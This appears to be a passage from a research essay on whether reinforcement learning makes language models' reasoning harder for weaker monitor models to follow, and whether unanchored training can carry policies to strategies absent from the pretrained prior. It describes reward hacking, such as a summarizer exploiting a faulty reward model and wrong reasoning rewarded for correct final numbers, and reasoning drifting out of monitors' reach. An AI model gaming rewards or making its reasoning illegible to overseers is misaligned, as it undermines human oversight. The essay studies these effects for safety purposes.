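| Qwen | 41%, 20% | 79% | 63% |

Before training, the models kept going after answering and invented new problems, so the researchers scored both the first answer and the last. The two scores cover different cases, and combined they show that Qwen already reached the right answer about 61% of the time. About two thirds of Qwen's gain from RLVR came from learning to stop, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn most of the task.

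To measure how well other models could follow the reasoning, the researchers cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and gave each fragment to three small chat models without the original question. Each small model guessed the final answer, and the score was how often its guess matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The method builds on earlier work, including *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which examines whether weaker models can follow a stronger model's reasoning, since developers may want cheap models to monitor expensive ones.

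The results below give the area under the curve of differences between RLVR and imitation over all the cutting points. A negative number means the RLVR model's reasoning was harder to follow. For the second row, the researchers chose checkpoints with similar accuracy to make sure the gap did not simply come from one method working better. In the third row, the readers were the models from the other four seeds, trained by the same method as the writer.

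| Comparison | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chat models as readers, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Small chat models as readers, equal accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Other seeds as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

The results match the hypothesis. Llama and Gemma, for which the task was new, became harder to follow under RLVR than under imitation, but Qwen did not. To check that the models were using their chains of thought, the researchers replaced chains with ones of similar length from other problems. This lowered the probability of the original answer in every group of runs.

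However, the experiment compares RLVR with imitation of clean, human-written solutions, not with the untrained model. The same gap would appear without any drift if imitation made the reasoning clearer than it was at the start and RLVR left it about as clumsy as before. Having the same readers score the untrained models' reasoning would show whether RLVR made it worse.

The measure also depends on more than wording. Many of the published RLVR samples from Llama are in plain but stilted English that states each quantity separately. In a problem about DVD sales, the imitation model starts with a multiplication, while the RLVR model makes two statements about the number of customers before calculating anything. A reader model given only the first half of such a chain sees less of the solution, even if every sentence is clear. The reader models were also very small, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters,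 so they may have failed on fragments that a person would follow easily.

Still, a few samples show the kind of change that the theory predicts. For a girl who has 2 fewer jewels than a boy with 25, an RLVR-trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23", which reverses the subtraction but states the right answer. An RLVR-trained Gemma had to find the total number of friends of Lily, who has 50, and Amy, who has 20 more. It gave Lily 50 + 50 = 100 friends, then added 20 to reach the correct total of 120. Both chains earned the full reward because the program checked only the final number. These may be errors that a small model would make anyway, and the reward did nothing to correct them.

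Sullivan and Koller interpret the lower scores when other seeds are the readers to mean that each run drifted in its own direction. However, models trained by imitation all copied the same solutions, so they share a style and should read each other's text easily, while RLVR models had no common text to copy. If each run did drift in its own direction, chance and the side effects of other updates are likelier causes than the reward, which was the same in every run.

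The claim about new tasks rests on two models for which the task was hard and one, Qwen, for which it was easy, and Qwen differs from the other two in ways besides its starting accuracy. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the models were small, that they used only one dataset, and that the drift did not make the reasoning nearly as illegible as that of some frontier models. They also did not test the trade-off between drift and reward experimentally, although it is the result with the greatest practical consequences.

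### Dense prose in what models write for people

Readers also complain about the finished replies of current models. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", written in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, which means that only owners can merge. To find out whether such complaints have a basis, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models by Anthropic, OpenAI and two other developers, along with essays and some chats from five smaller open models. They counted features that earlier research on reading had linked to difficulty:

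- verbs that normally need a living subject, used with a thing, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail"
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- three or more nouns in a row, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- clauses without an optional "that", long distances between related words, and rare word combinations

All nine recent models used more inanimate subjects with such verbs, and more rare word combinations, than human writers did. Most also had longer distances between related words, more stacked nouns, and more clauses without "that" in conversation. The human conversation sample came from film subtitles, whose short spoken lines naturally contain fewer long constructions. The essays give a fairer comparison because students had written on the same prompts. In the essays, the difference was clear mainly for inanimate subjects and rare combinations. The researchers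 counted features and did not test how well people understood the text.

They also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the difficult features became less common, which suggests that the models had used them where simpler wording would have meant the same thing. Machine translation tends to make any text more conventional, but the Llama models' text changed little, so translation alone can't fully explain the drop. Among three versions of Olmo, an open model, the effect grew from the pretrained version to the chat version to the reasoning version, which suggests that later training stages are responsible.

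Clark and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to test one possible cause. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each sentence could take a shorter or a longer form, such as without or with "that", and both counted as correct. They varied the size of a length penalty and ran each setting with and without a KL penalty.

Without the KL penalty, any length penalty led the model to drop "that" in over 98% of cases, whereas people choose according to context and tend to keep the word when what follows is hard to predict. The tendency spread to similar phrases that never appeared in training, such as "sure that", but only one of four unrelated constructions also shifted toward its shorter form. The KL penalty slowed the change but did not prevent it.

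In the runs with neither penalty, the reward was the same for both forms, yet the model ended up using the short one between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. Chance alone determined the choice, but both forms were common English from the start.

The experiment links the loss of optional words to a length penalty, not to RLVR in general. Clark and colleagues speculate that rewards for correct answers, combined with limits on how much text a model can handle at once, create a similar pressure in commercial models. Outsiders don't know which penalties the developers of those models use, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains of thought grew steadily longer during training, so rewarding correct answers doesn't automatically favor brevity. The study also measured replies rather than chains of thought, and companies often train replies on human preferences as well.

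Difficult prose also does not seem to be an unavoidable result of progress. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features of difficult prose. In eight of these, the uncertainty ranges did not overlap.

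## Whether these cases show that compounding updates escape the prior

A policy learns only from outputs that it samples itself. Some researchers infer that reinforcement learning keeps a model near its pretrained behavior, since the model never tries anything very unlikely. The cases of drift and degenerate text suggest an argument against this inference:

1. Training without an anchor produced text that the pretrained model would almost never write.
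2. The policy reached this text through many small updates, each building on the last, and not through one lucky sample.
3. The same process acts on behavior in general, including which strategy a model pursues.

If all three premises hold, a learner's habit of trying only likely things is no reliable brake, because each update changes what is likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) state the opposing view most clearly in *RL's Razor*. They write that sampling from the model's own distribution at every step limits learning to outputs that already had a non-negligible probability under the base model, the model before reinforcement learning. This is true of the first batch, but whether it is true of the hundredth depends on how the first 99 updates changed the model.

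### How improbable the text was

The most famous samples are weak evidence for the first premise because many of them are repetitive, and pretrained models also fall into loops without reinforcement learning. The sender in the translation game ended a caption with "table" six times in a row, and the bargaining agents repeated "i". According to *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on text-recognition models, Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that a repeated phrase becomes more probable each time it occurs. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that even one repetition of a sentence in the context raised the probability of repeating it again in more than 90% of cases. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between such loops and repetition in the training data, so the looping comes at least partly from human text.

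Suppose a network repeats a word with probability one in 10,000, repeats it again with probability one in 100, and continues with probabilities of 50%, 80% and 90%. After the first copy, the probability of five more in a row is then about one in three million. If each repetition had the same one-in-10,000 chance, it would be one in 10^20. The first repetition is also common enough to sample, since it would occur about 36 times in a pass through 30,000 captions of 12 tokens.

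Lee and colleagues attribute the repetition to the lack of an incentive to end a message, which fits this account. Once the end-of-message token becomes less probable, the sender has to fill the remaining positions with something. Training may have changed little more than that token's probability, and a tendency to loop could have produced the repetition.

The training data never linked "punk" with "child", and a repetition loop doesn't replace one noun with another, so neither explains why the networks used "punk" to mean "child". The same pair of networks described a toddler eating a snack at a table as "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". The receiver's German sentence was about a child reading a book at a table, so "punk" conveyed the child, but the snack was lost.

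However, "punk" was probably not astronomically unlikely at the start, because the sender had to sample it before the reward could favor it. Suppose 1,000 training captions mention a child and the sender processes each one ten times. It then samples a word for the child 10,000 times, so a word with a one-in-10,000 chance would appear about once. A uniform distribution over the sender's roughly 20,000 tokens would give each a one-in-20,000 chance, and the entropy bonus pushed the sender toward that distribution. The sender may therefore have sampled "punk" a few times by chance.

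The best-measured case is the summarization policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained with the weakest KL penalty in their sweep. The average surprise of a policy's text under its reference model is the KL divergence plus the policy's entropy, so it can't be less than the divergence. This policy's divergence was 250 nats, so its summaries averaged at least 5.2 nats of surprise per token over 48 tokens. Ordinary text with a probability of 0.1 per token averages 2.3 nats. By this comparison, a typical summary was at least 10^60 times less probable than ordinary text of the same length. The first premise is much more certain for this policy, which had learned to exploit a faulty reward model, than for agents whose reward didn't depend on wording.

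### Whether many small updates did it

A summary with a probability of e^−250, or about 10^−109, is too improbable for any training run to sample from the starting model. The policy must have passed through intermediate versions, each making text of this kind more probable than the one before. For "punk" and "table", a chance sample early in training remains possible, but later updates would still have had to make the behavior common.

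Published learning curves are consistent with gradual change but don't establish it. In the translation game, the German improved during training while the English quickly became less probable under a separate language model. Each point on such a curve is an average over many messages, so a slight oddity in every message can look the same as gibberish in a few. A sudden change in the samples is also consistent with small updates, because an output whose log-odds rise steadily stays too rare to notice until late in the run.

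KL divergence is also hard to interpret because it rises when a policy becomes narrower as well as when its text becomes stranger. If a policy always writes the same correct 1,000-token solution, and the base model gives its tokens an average probability of 0.8, the policy's KL divergence from the base model is 223 nats. That is almost as high as the summarization policy's, even though the text is ordinary.

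A few oversized updates could also have caused some of the damage. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. At their usual learning rate, the model answered 97% of training problems correctly by the end, but at five times that rate it answered only 54% correctly. Doubling the KL penalty at the higher rate brought accuracy back to 96% when the model wrote eight answers per question, but accuracy reached only 52% with sixteen answers. These runs measured accuracy, not language, but they show that step size alone can severely reduce a policy's performance.

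One could test whether compounding or instability produced the strange text at the end of a run by computing that text's probability under every saved version of the policy. Compounding should make the log-probability climb over many versions, whereas instability should make it jump between two neighboring ones. Lee and colleagues plotted averages instead, which can't distinguish the two.

### From strange wording to strange strategy

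The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Lee and colleagues believe that their findings apply generally to policy-gradient training of models that generate language, but this is a claim about text. The conclusion about likely behavior concerns strategies, meaning ways of earning reward that many different texts can carry out.

A text can be improbable while its strategy is common. The bargaining agents' "i i can i i i everything else" is a rare way to make an ordinary request for objects. An agent can also use a rare strategy while writing ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues' word-by-word agent learned to keep demanding the hat and the ball until its simulated partner gave in, which it could do in plain English. But we don't know how often the agent would have bargained like this before reinforcement learning, so we can't yet count this as a low-prior strategy.

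One argument against extending these cases to strategies is that gibberish is easier to reach. Far more strings break the rules of English than follow them, and a policy can leave English through a series of small changes, such as dropping one article and then another. A competent but extreme strategy may need many steps to be right together, with no reward for getting only some of them right.

Suppose a strategy has ten steps, and the base model takes each one 5% of the time, independently, like the omitted articles in the earlier example. If every step earns a little reward, training can reinforce each one separately, just as it did the omissions. If only the complete sequence earns reward, it would appear about once in 80 billion batches of 128 outputs. If any three particular steps together earn some reward, an example would appear about once in 60 batches. Compounding can therefore carry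 a policy to a very improbable strategy if the intermediate versions earn reward, but it doesn't help the policy cross a gap where they earn none.

Drift under an indifferent reward is an even weaker model for how a policy might learn a strategy. Chance and side effects are enough to make a policy lose ordinary grammar, since almost any large change will disrupt it. They are very unlikely to produce a working plan, because few possible plans work. On this view, the drift cases show that unanchored policies can lose habits the reward doesn't protect, but leave open whether they acquire new abilities.

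One reply is that some drift was coherent. The pair that used "punk" for "child" had built a small convention rather than merely losing English, and the executor that built spearmen when told to build swordmen benefited from doing so. The policies had learned something useful that no human instruction or dialogue contained.

These are still single substitutions, each of which could increase reward by itself. A convention that needed ten new words before any of them helped would, like the ten-step strategy, earn no reward for the intermediate steps. The coherent cases therefore weaken the claim that drift is always mere decay, but they don't show that drift can produce a complex plan.

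Another reply is that the same weight updates that change wording also change behavior, as in the hint-following that Soubki and colleagues observed. But copying a suggested letter takes one step, and the policy had many examples of it from the start, because even random guesses often match the hint.

### What current training does to reasoning

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing behavior comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared models trained by RLVR with their starting versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The main mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

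The RLVR models solved more problems than the models they were trained from with one attempt per problem, but fewer with tens or hundreds of attempts. One RLVR model led by nearly 30 points at one attempt on a hard mathematics test and still fell behind with more attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version at 128 attempts. In a training run without a KL penalty, one-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

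Sharpening would produce these curves. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is 23%. A base model that catches up at 256 attempts was therefore already producing many of the solutions at rates that training could reinforce.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems that the models could still solve. The base model solved 25 of these and gave at least one valid chain of thought for 24. The RLVR model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. The curves had the same shape in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

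They also scored the RLVR model's answers under the base model. The answers were about as probable as the base model's own more likely answers, which suggests ordinary reasoning. This test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model per problem. A few very unusual tokens also have little effect on perplexity, the measure they used. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten tokens that each have a probability of one in a million, its perplexity rises by only about 15%.

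Pass@k counts solved problems, so a base model and an RLVR model can score the same on a problem they solve in completely different ways. The pass@k curves are good evidence that RLVR seldom made new problems solvable in these runs, but weaker evidence that it never found a new method. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer or larger training would change the result.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter chat model trained on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, either by imitation or by GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the reinforcement learning models kept much more of their earlier skill on unrelated tests and had moved less from the starting model in KL divergence.

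To find the cause, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own samples and two from fixed examples, and one of each pair also learned from wrong answers. The methods that used the model's own samples caused less forgetting, whether or not they used wrong answers. This supports the claim that sampling only outputs the model already finds likely restrains training in practice, even without an anchor.

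The study is limited evidence about drift for two reasons. The divergence that best predicted forgetting was measured from the base model to the trained one, and divergence in that direction barely increases when the trained model starts producing new kinds of output. Large gains in accuracy can also require very little divergence. Going from 26.1% to 42.5% correct, as in Yue's run, can take as little as 0.06 nats per answer.

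Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and under certain conditions, policy gradients reach the perfect policy closest to the starting one. If the policy can adjust every output separately, the result is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out. If the starting model is right 1% of the time, every correct answer, ordinary or bizarre, becomes 100 times more probable. A bizarre correct solution that started at one in a trillion therefore ends at one in ten billion. In this idealized case, thousands of compounding updates produce the same policy as filtering out the starting model's wrong answers once.

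This is a serious objection to the compounding argument for RLVR, but it depends on the policy learning to avoid every wrong answer. If a model can't tell which of its attempts will fail, and one method stays at 80% success while another stays at 90%, the better method keeps gaining probability. With a step size of 0.1, its log-odds rise by 0.01 per update, so a method that starts at one in a million reaches even odds after about 1,380 updates, provided the policy samples it often enough. The theorem also assumes that any mixture of possible policies is itself a possible policy, which is generally not true of neural networks. The closest perfect policy can also be far from the base model, at a distance of 13.8 nats if the base model succeeds once in a million attempts.

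Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested more directly whether a model finds a method it hasn't learned. They invented arithmetic puzzles in which symbols such as "e7" stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and all sums wrap around at 11. Each puzzle lists operations and gives either the starting number or the result, and the solver must find the other. A solver can work forward through the operations or undo them from the end. Undoing them suits puzzles that ask for the starting number.

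The model first learned to imitate solutions that used the forward method, the backward method, or a mixture of both, on puzzles with 2 to 5 operations. It then trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles with 6 to 9 operations, with a reward only for the right answer.

| Methods in the imitation examples | Kind of puzzle | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | Find the result | 97.1% | 99.3% |
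| Forward only | Find the start | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Backward only | Find the result | 11.9% | 11.6% |
| Backward only | Find the start | 38.9% | 96.0% |
| Both | Find the result | 64.3% | 97.1% |
| Both | Find the start | 27.1% | 94.1% |

The model that had seen both methods learned within about 40 updates which one to use for each kind of puzzle. The models that had seen only one never learned the other. On puzzles that needed the backward method, the forward-only model stayed close to the 9.1% accuracy of random guessing among 11 symbols. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report seeing no new strategies emerge in any of their experiments.

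Reinforcement learning did improve a method the model already had. If errors at different steps are independent, 38.9% accuracy on puzzles averaging 7.5 operations means an error rate of about 12% per operation, and 96.0% means about 0.5%. A flawless solution to a 100-operation puzzle would occur about three times in a million attempts at the first rate and 58% of the time at the second. Nobody tested puzzles that long, but the arithmetic answers part of the objection about steps that must all be right together. When the steps are of the same kind, the policy gets the rewards it needs from shorter problems, and very improbable solutions to longer ones can become common.

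Combining different skills was harder. In another experiment, the model had to solve a chain of puzzles, using each answer in the next. When the imitation examples included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without two-part chains in the examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this result is in tension with 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

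All of these runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, or higher in the ablations, so they are evidence about anchored training of a small model over 500 to 1,000 updates. An unanchored policy might have found the missing method, or it might have got worse.

The main evidence on the other side is *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025), which Sullivan and Koller cite as showing that language models can develop novel behavior under RLVR when the tasks are new to the models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also acknowledge that new reasoning abilities appear to emerge from continued reinforcement learning on challenging problems, and call the mechanism perhaps the most important open question raised by their work. If such abilities do emerge, sharpening describes shorter runs better than longer ones.

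Sullivan and Koller's own experiment gives some support to the reply from new tasks, since Llama's accuracy on school arithmetic rose from about 8% to 23%. But a model that succeeds 8% of the time receives rewards in nearly every batch, so its gain doesn't show that the successful solutions were absent at the start.

### Weak priors and cheap anchors

The early agents were so small that their results may not apply to current models. Lee's sender scored 34.05 BLEU on talks of the kind it had learned from but only 27.18 on captions, so its English was already less reliable when the game began. The bargaining network had learned English only from its game. A weak prior leaves more probability on odd words, so a policy gradient has more of them to reinforce, and it provides less knowledge of the language to counteract them.

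Larger models still drift, however. A summarization policy with at least 1.3 billion parameters drifted into misspelled slang, and the far larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. The second case is less extreme, because a model trained on both languages already has a fair chance of switching between them. A strong prior probably slows drift by making the first odd samples rarer, but it can't correct a reward model that scores those samples highly.

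An anchor to the pretrained model easily prevents most of the gibberish, as it did in the sentiment task and the translation game. This is a reason to use anchors, but it doesn't refute the argument that compounding updates escape the prior, which concerns training without an anchor, as in many recent recipes for reasoning models.

An anchor that preserves wording may also do little to prevent a change of strategy. Suppose a model pursues some strategy in one answer out of 1,000, and training makes it do so every time, in the same words it would have used before. The divergence is ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, for the entire answer, which is 0.0014 nats per token over a 5,000-token chain of thought. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty is 0.35, so the change still increases total reward if the strategy raises the success rate by more than 35 percentage points. The summarization policy's strange wording,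 at 250 nats, would have been penalized by 12.5, so a KL penalty discourages gibberish much more than it does a fluent change of strategy.

In one run, Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. Accuracy with one attempt was about the same as without the penalty, but the model solved far fewer problems within 128 attempts. One run isn't enough to explain the drop, but the result counts against the expectation that an anchor preserves the range of a model's abilities.

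### An experiment that would decide

Testing whether compounding updates escape the prior requires matched runs with and without an anchor, starting from the same model and using the same tasks, random seeds and number of samples. The arithmetic puzzles of Krishnamurthy and colleagues would be a good starting point. A researcher could teach a model only the forward method, train it on puzzles that need the backward method, and set the KL penalty to zero in half of the runs.

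Another group of runs should select the best answers from the starting model without sampling from an updated one. If these runs find the same strategies with the same number of samples, compounding has contributed nothing. The reward should also vary, so that some runs reward only the final answer and others give partial credit for each correctly undone operation. If the compounding argument is right, the runs with partial credit should succeed. If the objection about gaps is right, the policy should stay near chance without partial credit.

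The researcher would then have to score whole strategies, because the probability of one particular text reveals little about the probability of the plan behind it. A separate program can label each answer by its method, as Krishnamurthy's team did with simple rules. For a strategy S, the probability under the base model is

P₀(S) = average over the policy's outputs of [1 if x uses S, otherwise 0] · π₀(x)/π(x)

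where π₀ is the base model and π is the trained policy. The formula lets the researcher estimate the frequency of a strategy that is too rare to sample from the base model directly. It is exact only if the trained policy can still produce every wording in which the base model would carry out the strategy. If the policy has abandoned some of those wordings, the estimate will be too low, and a common strategy in new words will look rare.

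Sampling directly from the base model guards against this mistake. If a million answers contain no example of the strategy, its probability is below about three in a million with 95% confidence. To separate wording from strategy, the researcher should also have people or other models rewrite the trained policy's answers in plain English, then check whether the base model ever pursues the same strategy.

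The third premise would gain support if the unanchored runs repeatedly learned a working strategy that was missing from the million base samples, and the runs that selected only from the starting model did not. If the unanchored policies wrote strange text but every successful strategy also appeared in the base samples, the drift cases would be evidence only about language. If a new strategy did appear, comparing these runs with the anchored ones would show whether an anchor blocks both the strategy and the strange text, or only the text.
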